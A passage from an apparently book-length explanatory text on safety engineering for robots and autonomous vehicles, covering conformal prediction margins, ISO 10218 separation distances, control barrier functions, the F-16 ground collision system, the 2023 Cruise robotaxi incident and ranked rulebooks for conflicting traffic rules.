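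Geometry explains much of the difference between the rule about the footprint and the rule about the middle point. The middle of a well-placed cube is 6.65 cm from the forbidden cell, and only about one perception error in ten is large enough to cover that distance. The footprint rule leaves a third of that margin, so it is much more sensitive to perception errors.

A rule's purpose should determine how it is read. If the centre cell is a hole, the position of the cube's middle point matters most, because it roughly determines whether the cube tips in. If the cell has wet paint, any contact along the path does damage. If it is a no-parking zone, only where the cube comes to rest matters. Waldner and colleagues recommend issuing each rule with the measurement its drafters had in mind. They realised how many readings were possible only when they built the environment and tried to enforce the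 rule, which suggests that drafters should see a prototype before they settle the wording.

### How far the study reaches

The experiment took place entirely in simulation, with one task and eleven short laws, one of which the team added during some of the runs. The cube could not rotate, which removed a source of error present with real objects. The simulator set the sign's colour from the cube's true position, so the part of the law that depended on the sign was always applied to correct facts. The team only rescored the runs under the four readings, so the table does not show how an agent would behave if it planned for a more lenient reading, and such an agent might comply less strictly.

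The exact percentages therefore apply only to this grid and world model, and a better model would narrow the gap. The comparison between the size of the errors and the room available applies much more widely, as does the finding that legal reasoning was fast. It took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, while the planner needed 12.5 seconds for each push.

The laws could also change during a run. In 152 of 400 runs, the cube was in the centre when the team inserted a rule that sent it back to its starting cell. In most of those runs, it was there under a green permission that the change revoked. The repair duty got it out by the next step in 114 of the 152. Accurate facts therefore include which rules are currently in force, as well as where things are.

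### Choosing the size of the cushion

Waldner and colleagues found their 4 cm cushion by trying different sizes, and they suggest conformal prediction as a way to deal with the largest errors. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a record of past errors into a margin with a known failure rate. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), about a robot that balances on a ball, applies it to moving obstacles. The builder records *n* errors, sorts them from smallest to largest and chooses an acceptable miss rate *α*. Then:

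```
cushion = k-th smallest error,  where k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up
```

With 99 recorded errors and a miss rate of 10 per cent, *k* is 90, so the cushion equals the 90th smallest error. If the next error comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked by size. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being no larger than the cushion. This argument does not depend on how the neural network works or require the errors to follow a bell curve.

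For the cube, the same calculation would give a cushion of roughly 6.7 cm, but only 4.3 cm is available. The builder would then know that, at the world model's current accuracy, the cube cannot pass the forbidden cell with 90 per cent assurance on each push. Conformal prediction does not improve that accuracy. The builder could reduce the cushion a little by recording only the part of each error that points towards the forbidden cell, but would probably need a better camera or wider cells.

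The guarantee also covers only one prediction at a time. To keep the chance of any miss below 10 per cent over ten predictions, the builder can limit each one to a miss rate of 1 per cent, which requires a cushion of about 19 cm for the cube. Guaranteeing a lower miss rate also requires more recordings, at least 99 for 1 per cent and at least 999,999 for one in a million.

### Conformal prediction on a physical arm

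The cushion can vary in size. In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) used cameras to predict where the joints of a person near a robot arm would be over the next fraction of a second. Their network also estimates the uncertainty of its prediction for each joint. They divide each recorded error by that estimate before sorting, then multiply by the estimate again to get the cushion, so an elbow hidden behind a box gets a wider cushion than one in plain view. The arm continues only if it could stop before any of these cushions touches it.

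In every test on a physical Franka arm, the arm stopped before the operator could reach it. The number of trials is not reported, so the tests demonstrate the method but do not measure its failure rate. The figures come from recordings of human movement. The typical margin took up 7.6 times less space than under an industrial standard that assumes a person may move at 2 m/s in any direction, so the arm would have to stop less often.

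The margins missed the true position of a joint 1.6 times in 10,000, against a target of once in 10,000, possibly because the calibration and test recordings showed different people. Without conformal calibration, the network's own uncertainty estimates missed 68 times in 10,000. This is good evidence that builders should check a network's uncertainty estimates against recorded errors before using them as safety margins.

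Thumm and colleagues also estimated the chance of a dangerous failure at just below the limit of one in a million per hour for the safety level that such robots commonly need. They assumed that a person is in the arm's path for 2.3 minutes of each hour. If risk grows in proportion to exposure, someone in its path for the full hour would face about 26 times the risk.

### When the recorded errors no longer apply

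Conformal prediction can fail when new errors do not resemble the recorded ones. In *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) studied a system that estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation from images. They calibrated it on computer-generated images and tested it on real ones. In up to 43.5 per cent of the test images, the system produced a plausible range of answers that did not include the true one, with no sign that anything was wrong. When they altered the computer-generated images to look like real ones and calibrated again, such failures fell to at most 3.3 per cent. A cushion that Waldner and colleagues calibrated in their simulator could fail in the same way on a real table.

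Conditions also change while a robot works. One response is to treat unfamiliar situations as dangerous, which *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) does with a conformal threshold on the world model's uncertainty. But a model's predictions can be wrong even when its measured uncertainty is low. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) simulated a car entering a slippery zone that made it 1.5 times faster than its world model predicted. The uncertainty score, which measures disagreement among several networks, hardly changed before the car crashed, because the networks all made the same error.

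Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the cameras show a moment later, and adjust the cushion accordingly. With their settings, each miss lowers the program's allowed miss rate by four percentage points, which widens the cushion, and each success raises the allowed rate by one point. These adjustments balance when one prediction in five misses, so over a long run the actual miss rate settles there even if conditions keep changing. Several misses may still come together when they are most dangerous.

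The method was tested in 480 runs that compared four systems on a physical arm tipping a tomato into a bin. When the camera images were out of date, the method rescued twice as many failing attempts as the best of the other systems. But the cushion can grow only after an error has appeared, so the method does little when the first error is large enough to end the attempt.

### Facts about what things are

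Many rules depend on what an object is as well as where it is. A home robot should give a person more room than a sofa, so a wrong label can be as harmful as a wrong position. Conformal prediction can handle this by giving each object a set of possible labels. In *CoSMO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the robot applies the largest clearance that any label in the set requires.

On a four-legged robot, the most likely label was correct 58 per cent of the time, while the sets of possible labels contained the true one 90.7 per cent of the time, against a target of 90. But the robot still broke a required clearance in 5 of 30 trials and reached its goal in only 14. A 90 per cent target is modest when a single trip involves many labels. The robot also adds no extra clearance when no known label fits an object. It would be more cautious to give unknown objects the largest clearance.

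The team's simulations suggest that this caution makes the robot less effective. Giving every obstacle the largest clearance reduced violations from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent of runs, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed from 13.8 to 8.7 per cent. Combining several facts may narrow the possibilities with less loss of performance. For example, if something is either a pedestrian or a traffic light, and it is crossing the road, it is a pedestrian. Manas and colleagues describe a method that rules out inconsistent combinations in this way and shrinks the sets of possibilities by up to 80 per cent.

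### What a builder should measure

Speed limits are among the easiest rules to supply with accurate facts, but a poor choice of measurement can still hide errors. New cars in the European Union must have a system that uses cameras and satellite positioning to determine the current limit. IoTA's *Regulatory gap affecting intelligent speed assist performance* (2026) explains that EU rules assess the system's accuracy over the distance driven. Thatcham Research, a British centre funded by motor insurers, instead checked three cars at each point where the limit changed. The worst was 91 per cent accurate by distance but only 74 per cent accurate at these points, according to Bodyshop Magazine's *Thatcham Research calls for Intelligent Speed Assist rethink*. The best, a BMW i5, scored 98 per cent by distance and 90 per cent at these points. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech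 fails real-world tests* adds that all the cars displayed limits that do not exist in Britain, including 100 mph.

Measuring accuracy by distance can hide errors at changes in the speed limit, because most of a journey takes place between changes. On a 10 km route with ten changes, a car that registered every new limit 100 metres late would be 90 per cent accurate by distance but wrong at every change. Averaging the hospital cart's accuracy over hours of empty corridor would hide errors in the same way. Its builder should measure errors when somebody is close to the 1.5-metre boundary and count missed people separately from false alarms.

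Those counts can then be used to calculate how often the cart will keep its rule. In *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) start with a table of how often a detector mistakes each kind of object for another. They combine this table with the robot's controller to compute the probability that the robot will satisfy a formal rule.

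The builder also needs to know whether errors persist from one image to the next. Suppose the detector misses a patient in 2 per cent of images, and the cart hits her only after three misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance of three in a row is 8 in a million. If the detector misses her because she is under a blanket, it will probably miss her in all three images, and the chance is close to 2 per cent.

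Finally, the builder should repeat Waldner and colleagues' comparison between estimated and true facts. In a real corridor, the builder can record people's positions with a separate, more accurate tracking system, then run the cart's software on both those positions and the cart's own estimates. If the cart follows its rule much more often with the tracked positions, the builder should improve the sensors or enlarge the cushion. If the results are nearly the same, the problem is in the planner or the rule. The builder can also use the recorded errors to set a conformal cushion, but has to collect them again whenever the cart gets a new camera or moves to a different ward.

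## Calculating when to intervene and choosing a safe response

Suppose a robot arm in a factory is picking parts out of a tray when a worker walks up to collect a finished one, and the rule is that the arm must be still before she can touch it. The arm takes time to stop, and she keeps walking while it brakes, so the software has to calculate how close she can get before braking must start. Engineers call this speed and separation monitoring.

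### The protective distance

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives the usual calculation:

```
S = v_h·(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r
```

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v_h·(T_r + T_s) | How far the person walks while the arm reacts and stops | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m |
| v_r·T_r | How far the arm moves before its brakes act | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
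| S_s | The arm's stopping distance | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 m |
| C | How far a hand can get past the sensor before it registers | |
| Z_d, Z_r | Errors in the measured positions of the person and the arm | |

In the example, the person walks at 1.6 m/s and the arm moves towards her at 1.0 m/s. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop. If it slows evenly, its average speed while braking is 0.5 m/s. The distance is 0.89 m before the allowances, and 1.06 m after adding 13 cm for intrusion and 2 cm for each measurement error.

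Nearly three quarters of the 0.89 m is the person's walking, so a quicker stop helps mainly by reducing how far the person walks. Cutting the stopping time from 0.3 to 0.2 seconds reduces arm travel by 5 cm and walking by 16 cm.

The hospital cart needs far more room. At 1.5 m/s, braking at 1 m/s², it stops in about 1.1 m, which is enough if the patient is standing still. If she is walking towards it at 1.6 m/s and the cart takes 0.1 seconds to react, the gap between them shrinks by 3.8 m before it stops. Its rule requires another 1.5 m of clearance, so it has to start braking when she is 5.3 m away. At 0.5 m/s, it would not have to brake until she was 2.6 m away, and in a busy corridor the slower cart might well arrive sooner.

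The safe distance also grows as a robot's performance declines. In an example in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a robot initially needs 1.90 m. Weaker brakes add 0.70 m, a reaction 60 milliseconds slower adds 0.16 m, and poorer sensing adds 0.10 m, for a total of about 2.86 m. Software that still used the old figure would let the robot carry on with somebody 2 m away, so the builder has to keep measuring how quickly the robot stops.

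### Who chose the numbers

ISO 10218 is the main international standard for industrial robots. In February 2025, ISO (2025) published a new edition of its second part, which is for companies that install robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) describes how this edition absorbed a 2016 technical specification on robots that share a workspace with people, and turned recommended methods into requirements. The annex on separation distance is "normative", meaning that a company must follow it to comply.

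The walking speed of 1.6 m/s comes from another standard, ISO 13855, on where to place safety sensors. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives 2.0 m/s for a reaching arm. Neither figure covers people who run. Somebody running at 3 m/s covers 1.2 m in the example's 0.4 seconds, so she could reach the robot arm while it was still moving. Writing 3 m/s into the standard would protect her, but robot arms would stop more often and factories would need more floor space. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumes a lower speed, 0.8 m/s, because the workspace in its experiments was small. That may be reasonable at a workbench, but it is a judgement about how people behave there that can't be checked with the formula.

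ISO gave robot makers, installers, safety authorities, employers, trade unions and service companies the chance to help draft the standard. It covers workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it assumes that the people near the robot are working adults. A hospital therefore cannot use its numbers unchanged. A patient on crutches walks more slowly than 1.6 m/s but cannot jump aside, and a visiting child may run.

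A robot arm cannot keep its distance from a person while handing them a tool. For such jobs, ISO 10218 has a second method, power and force limiting, which allows contact but restricts how hard it can be. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition lists force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body. It distinguishes clamping, where the body part cannot move away, from a knock, where the body part can recoil.

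A force limit becomes a speed limit if the engineer treats the body region as a spring, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does:

```
maximum speed = F / √(k·m),  where 1/m = 1/m_r + 1/m_h
```

Here *F* is the permitted force, *k* is the stiffness of the body region, and *m_r* and *m_h* are the effective masses of the robot and the body region. Suppose the limit for a knock to the chest is 280 newtons, the stiffness is 25,000 newtons per metre, and the masses are 10 kg for the arm and 40 kg for the person. The arm may then move at up to 0.63 m/s, and halving the permitted force would halve that speed.

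The 2016 specification based its limits largely on the pressure that starts to hurt healthy adults. These limits are stricter than ones based on injury, and they reflect a decision that workers should not have to put up with pain so that robot arms can move faster. They still allow an arm to bump into people who never agreed to be touched. The annex with these limits is only advisory, although the 2025 edition requires companies to measure the forces and pressures of contact.

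### Slowing down as the margin shrinks

An engineer can also solve the distance formula for the arm's speed, which gives a speed limit that falls as the person approaches. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 m/s², a clearance of 0.25 m and a constant walking speed of 1.6 m/s for the person. With those settings, the limit is about 1.0 m/s at a distance of 1.5 m, 0.57 m/s at 1 m and zero at 0.49 m.

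A control barrier function is a more general way to slow a robot near a limit. The builder defines a margin *h*, which is positive while the robot is inside the limit and zero when it reaches the limit. The software then allows only commands that satisfy:

```
rate of change of h ≥ −γ·h
```

The margin may therefore shrink no faster than *γ* times its current size. Suppose the minimum distance is 1.0 m, the gap is 1.5 m and *γ* is 1 per second. The margin is 0.5 m, so the robot may approach at no more than 0.5 m/s. When the gap is 1.2 m, the maximum speed is 0.2 m/s. A robot that always approached at the maximum speed would have 18 cm of margin left after one second and 7 cm after two, and would never reach the minimum distance. If *γ* were 2 per second, the robot could approach at up to 1.0 m/s from the same 1.5 m gap, so a larger value lets it brake later.

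That example assumes a person who stands still. If she walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the gap shrinks too fast even if the robot stops, and the condition would require it to back away at 1.1 m/s. A robot with a wall behind it can't do that, so no command satisfies the condition. Parma and colleagues reduce the problem by basing *h* on the smallest distance they predict during a complete emergency stop, rather than on the current distance. If there is still no permitted command, their robot arm brakes as hard as it can, but the mathematical guarantee no longer applies.

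They compared the methods in simulations lasting 15,000 seconds, using recorded human movements. The arm completed 41 rounds of its task with the ordinary speed cap and 994 with a simple barrier function. With the barrier function, however, it strayed far from its planned path to avoid people, which could make it hit a machine or another worker. A second version, which required the arm to stay within a tube around the path, cut the average deviation by 63 per cent.

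Part of the improvement comes from using the person's measured speed and acceleration instead of a constant 1.6 m/s. This works as long as she keeps moving in roughly the same way. The controller updates its prediction 500 times a second, but an arm moving at 1 m/s needs 0.4 seconds to stop, and a person can turn and lunge in that time. The team chose *γ* with a search program that looked for fast movement with few path errors or safety violations, so somebody had to decide how much risk to accept for more speed.

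### The F-16's automatic pull-up

An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so it needs a different response. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on American F-16 fighters is a runtime monitor with one backup manoeuvre. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began recovering immediately and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the path is about to come too close to the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g.

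The height the system needs to recover an aircraft depends on the dive. An aircraft flying at 250 m/s, whose path curves upwards at a steady 4 g, loses about 210 m pulling out of a 30-degree dive and about 800 m pulling out of a 60-degree one. In both cases, it loses more height while rolling level. Popular Science described two incidents from 2020 in which pilots lost consciousness under high acceleration. The system took over at about 2,600 feet (790 m) above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet (1,220 m) in the other. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped complete the recovery.

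The system acts late because fighter pilots dive at the ground on purpose. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes an early rescue in which the system took over at the last possible second of a steep strafing attack. If it acted much earlier, it would interrupt attacks that were going well, and pilots would probably switch it off. Pilots can also override it, according to Defence Blog. The designers decided in advance that the system should defer to a conscious pilot's judgement but need no action from a pilot who has passed out.

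The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. *Auto GCAS*, by the F-16's maker Lockheed Martin, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s. The laboratory estimates that 75 per cent of F-16 deaths occur when a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98 per cent of those crashes.

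The 98 per cent estimate is a forecast, but the rescues are strong evidence that the system works, since an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has few other ways to survive. The counts don't include needless pull-ups, which would show how much the system interferes with normal flying.

The design works partly because the response suits nearly every situation that can trigger it. By then the aircraft is seconds from the ground, and pulling up is better than crashing whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or staring at a target. The software therefore does not need to detect the pilot's condition.

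### The robotaxi that pulled over

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan driven by a human hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise (2024) later filed two reports with California's utilities regulator, one by a law firm and one by Exponent, an engineering consultancy.

The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and its left front wheel ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. Within a tenth of a second it set off again with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

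Cruise had programmed the car to make an emergency stop after a severe collision and, after a less severe one, to pull over to the outermost lane to get out of the traffic. To choose between these responses, the software estimated where the contact had occurred, using its record of nearby objects just before the impact. The relevant laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software classified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over.

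A second error made this worse. The taxi was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move, but its map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place. The car stopped, 8.8 seconds after the impact, only because the woman's body was holding back a wheel and the software registered the difference in wheel speeds as a malfunction. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident. But the car's plan had no safe response for a person under the car whom the software had failed to locate. The car was trying to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", a term Koopman (2024) criticises in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. The usual definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and does not guarantee that the remaining risk is minimal. Koopman argues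 that the car should at least have waited for an instruction from Cruise's remote assistants, who connected to it within five seconds of the impact, by which time it was already moving.

The two analyses differ in emphasis on whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that the taxi had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, when she had just landed 6.55 m ahead. The taxi sent the braking command 0.25 seconds before contact. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman stresses that a computer that reacted at once would have had just enough time.

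After any contact that might involve a person, it seems better for a taxi to stay still until a human has checked, unless there is an immediate danger such as fire. A taxi that stays still unnecessarily blocks a lane for some minutes, while one that wrongly moves may kill somebody. Pulling over is sensible after another car has scraped the taxi's door, because a car standing in traffic may cause a second crash.

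Cruise's staff did not point out the dragging when they first briefed regulators. The law firm found that the staff had meant to rely on a video to show it. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks after the accident.

### When stopping means falling over

Switching off the power is the standard safe response for a factory machine, because the machine comes to rest and needs no energy or computation to stay there. But a two-legged robot balances by constantly adjusting its joints, so it falls if it loses power. A 35 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.7 m above the floor can release up to about 240 joules in a fall, more than a hundred times the energy of the 10 kg arm moving at 0.63 m/s.

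Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. The Siemens team had a small humanoid carry cubes around a cell 3 m long and 1.5 m wide. A light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone who steps through it, guarded the open side. When somebody broke a beam, a safety controller wirelessly signalled the robot to stop and stay balanced with its motors on.

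The last step took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds, partly because a walking robot often has one foot in the air and generally has to put it down before stopping. Stopping too abruptly can knock the robot over. A fixed arm does not have this problem, so a builder can usually make the arm safer by making it stop faster.

Ding and colleagues put the worst-case total at about 1.1 seconds. They seem to have used the usual wireless delay, because the parts add up to nearly 1.3 seconds with the longest delay their settings allow, 192 milliseconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 2 m in that time, in a cell only 3 m long, and the robot may be walking towards her as well.

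The team cut the wireless connection in four ways, three times each, and the robot reached a stable stand every time. Twelve successes are encouraging but still compatible with a failure rate of about one in five. In a conventional emergency stop that Siemens uses as a reference, two switches cut the power, and the calculated rate of dangerous failures for that part is about one in 700 million hours. Nobody has a comparable figure for the humanoid's balancing software, which runs on an ordinary computer without a safety rating.

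Ding and colleagues describe a partial remedy, a learned monitor that predicts whether the robot can still reach a balanced stop and intervenes before that becomes impossible. The F-16 system uses the same principle, but it makes its predictions using well-understood flight mechanics. The humanoid's monitor provides a probability learned from data, which is not yet enough for certification.

An IEEE (2025) study group found that most existing standards are written for robots that are fixed in place or stable without power. ISO is preparing ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. In mid-2026 it was a committee draft, open for comments from committee members. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a member of the working group, gives a three-year timetable from July 2025, so publication is unlikely before 2028. The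 draft excludes robots in homes and hospitals, and a second part will cover how companies install the machines.

China is moving faster. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the country's market regulator approved six national standards for humanoids in 2026, including one on how they perceive their surroundings. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that in August the industry ministry proposed at least 100 key standards by 2028, including on safety governance. For now, no finished international standard covers how a humanoid used near people should stop, so the cautious course for a builder is to keep people out of its reach while it moves.

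### A response for every state

A response has to be safe in every state in which the robot can trigger it. "Safe" can only mean no worse than the alternatives, since even the F-16's pull-up could hit another aircraft. This condition is still hard to meet, because people who write a rule usually picture a typical case, such as a scraped door, but the response also runs in every other case that triggers it.

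When one response does not suit every state, a builder can add a second and let the robot choose, but the robot may choose the wrong one. Cruise did this, and the choice then depended on sensor readings from the moments around a crash, when the sensors were least reliable. Suppose the hospital cart has to stop halfway through a doorway, where it blocks a resuscitation team. A builder could add the instruction "if you are in a doorway, roll clear before stopping", but if the cart had to stop because a patient fell in front of it, rolling clear would run her over.

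It is safer to keep the single response and reduce the number of states in which it does harm. The cart could wait outside a doorway until the far side is clear, and it could have a brake release so that a nurse can push it out of the way. Neither measure requires the cart to decide whose need is greater, but the cart will spend more time waiting at doors, and a prankster will also be able to push it.

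The builder then has to test the response. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends picking random moments to withdraw a robot's permission to act and comparing what it does with an approved plan. Random tests mostly sample the common states. If the cart spends two seconds of a ten-minute run in doorways, 200 random stops have about an even chance of missing the doorways. The tester should therefore also stop the cart in each doorway and lift on its route, and with a dummy lying against its wheels.

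## Handling rules that conflict

A driverless taxi pulls up behind a double-parked delivery van on a narrow street. The van blocks the taxi's lane, a solid line separates that lane from the oncoming one, and several cyclists are approaching on the other side. The taxi can't obey all of its rules until the van leaves, because they forbid it to cross the line, pass within 1.5 metres of a cyclist or hold up traffic.

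### Absolute, priced and ranked rules

Suppose the van's driver will be back in ten minutes and the last cyclist will have gone by in 90 seconds. The taxi has three options:

| Manoeuvre | Clearance missing | Delay | Time over the line | Total price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the van to leave | 0 m | 600 s | 0 s | 600 |
| Pass at once | 0.5 m | 0 s | 4 s | 70 |
| Pass after the cyclists | 0 m | 90 s | 4 s | 110 |

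If every rule is absolute, the program rejects all three options because each breaks at least one rule. The usual fallback is to stand still, so if the van has broken down, the taxi waits until somebody tows the van away.

An engineer can avoid this by assigning a penalty to each violation and having the taxi choose the action with the lowest total. The penalties in the table are 100 points per metre of missing clearance, 1 point per second of delay and 5 points per second over the line. Passing at once has the lowest total, so the taxi passes a cyclist with too little clearance in order to save a minute and a half.

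These penalties might have looked sensible in testing. With a single cyclist and a 20-second wait, passing afterwards adds 40 points and the taxi behaves well. But small delays add up, and more than 50 seconds outweighs half a metre of clearance. Raising the clearance penalty to 1,000 points per metre only moves the limit to 500 seconds, and the taxi would then accept ten seconds of delay to gain one centimetre. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) describe a general weakness of such penalties in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*: the right values depend heavily on the scenario, and people easily misread them.

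A strict ranking, which engineers call lexicographic, works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. Suppose clearance ranks first, delay second and the line third. The taxi compares clearance first and drops the option of passing at once, however much time it would save. It then compares the delays of the other two options and passes after the cyclists.

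The order of the rules still matters a great deal. If the rule about the line ranks above the rule about delay, the taxi waits ten minutes for the van. Strict rules can also cause long delays. On a busy cycle route, the taxi might wait an hour for a gap that a human driver would have found by edging out.

The engineer could instead write an exception for parked vans, as in defeasible logic. This works for conflicts that somebody has foreseen, but a set of 200 rules contains 19,900 pairs that might conflict. A single ranked list of the rules covers every pair.

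### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the driverless-car company nuTonomy ranked its rules. Each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a score, with zero for full compliance and higher scores for worse violations. If all speeding above a 45 km/h limit scored 1, the rule would give a car that had to exceed the limit no reason to choose 46 km/h over 90 km/h. A better score multiplies the time spent above the limit by the largest amount by which the car exceeds it. No outcome is completely forbidden, because the car must still act when every outcome is bad.

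A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order that can be partial, meaning that some pairs of rules have no ranking between them. The comparison works as follows:

```
Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if,
for every rule that x violates more than y does,
some higher-ranked rule exists that x violates less than y does.
```

Suppose the street is wide enough for the taxi to squeeze past the van without crossing the line. The rulebook ranks getting past the van highest and a short path lowest. Staying in lane and keeping clear of the van come in between, and neither ranks above the other. Either way of passing is better than stopping, but the rulebook does not determine whether to squeeze past in the lane or to cross the line and leave more room. Censi and colleagues tried ranking each of these two rules above the other on their test car, a Renault Zoe. The planned path stayed in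 the lane when lane keeping ranked higher and crossed the line when clearance did.

A regulator could use this freedom to fix only the priorities that matter to the public. Censi and colleagues proved that a manufacturer can then rank two previously unordered rules, merge two rules of equal rank, or add a new rule below all the others, without any of these changes reversing a preference the regulator has settled. A new rule placed any higher could overturn earlier decisions. Merging usually means adding the two rules' scores with weights, which lets the robot trade one off against the other but never against a higher-ranked rule.

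nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules. The team estimated that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals", arranged in about a dozen priority groups.

One test shows how a single priority can change which way the car steers. The planner received false information that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed 12.9 metres to stop, which was too far even if the vehicles had been stationary. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the oncoming lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake and reduced the impact speed. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit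 the vehicle that was driving on the wrong side.

The second ranking therefore allows a harder crash in exchange for a better legal position. One argument for it is that the driver in the oncoming lane had done nothing wrong, but a carmaker also has a financial reason to prefer it. Censi and colleagues concluded that priorities of this kind should be set in national or global regulations after an informed public debate, rather than by engineers.

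### Turning a ranking into one number

Under a strict ranking, a negligible difference on a higher rule can outweigh a large difference on a lower one. In an example from Halder and colleagues, where lower scores are better, a plan that scores 3.005 on the higher rule and 100 on the lower one beats a plan that scores 3.006 and 2. Strict rankings are also slow to apply, because the standard method handles one rule at a time. It finds the best possible score for the top rule, holds that score fixed while it searches for the best score on the next rule, and continues down the list.

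The planner that Halder and colleagues published in April 2026 deals with both problems. It first rounds each violation to one of a few levels, so that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h can count the same and exceeding it by 10 km/h counts as worse. It then writes each level as a binary number and joins these in order of rank into a single number. The planner looks for the manoeuvre with the lowest number.

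Their example is close to the case of the van. A broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, and the rules are to avoid collisions (levels 0 to 1), make progress (0 to 6) and stay in lane (0 to 3), in that order:

| Plan | Collision | Progress | Lane | Binary | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 001 01 | 5 |
| Passes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 001 10 | 6 |
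| Gets furthest but does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 001 11 | 7 |
| Stays in lane, makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 101 00 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 100 00 | 48 |

A collision adds 32 to the number. The worst scores for progress and lane keeping together add 27, so they can never outweigh a collision. In effect, the method turns the ranking back into numerical penalties, but sets them so that minor violations can never add up to a serious one. This works only because every score has a maximum.

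Rounding changes some decisions. The plan that gets furthest makes slightly more progress than the one above it in the table, so an exact ranking would place it higher. After rounding, both have level 1 for progress, so their order depends on lane keeping. That seems an improvement here, but whoever chooses the levels also chooses which differences to ignore. In the team's tests, finer levels gave results closer to the exact ranking.

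To find the lowest number, the planner generates about 11,000 three-second trajectories in 20 rounds. Each round focuses more closely on the best trajectories found so far. Because the planner only samples the possibilities, it can miss the best one.

Halder and colleagues tested the planner with twelve ranked rules in simulated traffic. At a busy junction, the car moved out of its lane to let an ambulance pass, returned, and braked hard when an impatient driver cut in front of it. Across 1,750 scenarios from a public collection, the planner took 0.38 seconds on average, compared with 4.9 seconds for the rule-by-rule method. The rule-by-rule method found no solution in 51.3 per cent of the scenarios. Where both methods worked, their plans were almost equally good. The planner also did at least as well as each of five other search methods in 74 to 93 per cent of scenarios.

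This is strong evidence that a computer can apply a strict ranking of realistic length fast enough to be useful. A car at 50 km/h travels about 5 metres in 0.38 seconds, so the method suits planning better than emergency braking. The team assumed in its tests that other vehicles keep a constant velocity, and it has not yet tried the planner on a real car.

The twelve-rule list ranks staying in lane sixth and keeping to the schedule last. With that order, a car behind a broken-down van would apparently stay there, whereas under the three-rule list it would drive round the van. Both orders are reasonable in their own setting, and the algorithm applies either one equally well. Halder and colleagues recommend that a safety operator or an automatic checker approve any manoeuvre that deliberately breaks a rule, and that the car carry out a fail-safe manoeuvre if it does not receive approval.

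### When every option harms someone

A ranking can't determine which of two options to choose when both have the same scores. The robot with the consequence engine had always rescued a single small robot standing in for a person. To create a tie, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, sent two of these stand-ins towards a virtual hole from equal distances.

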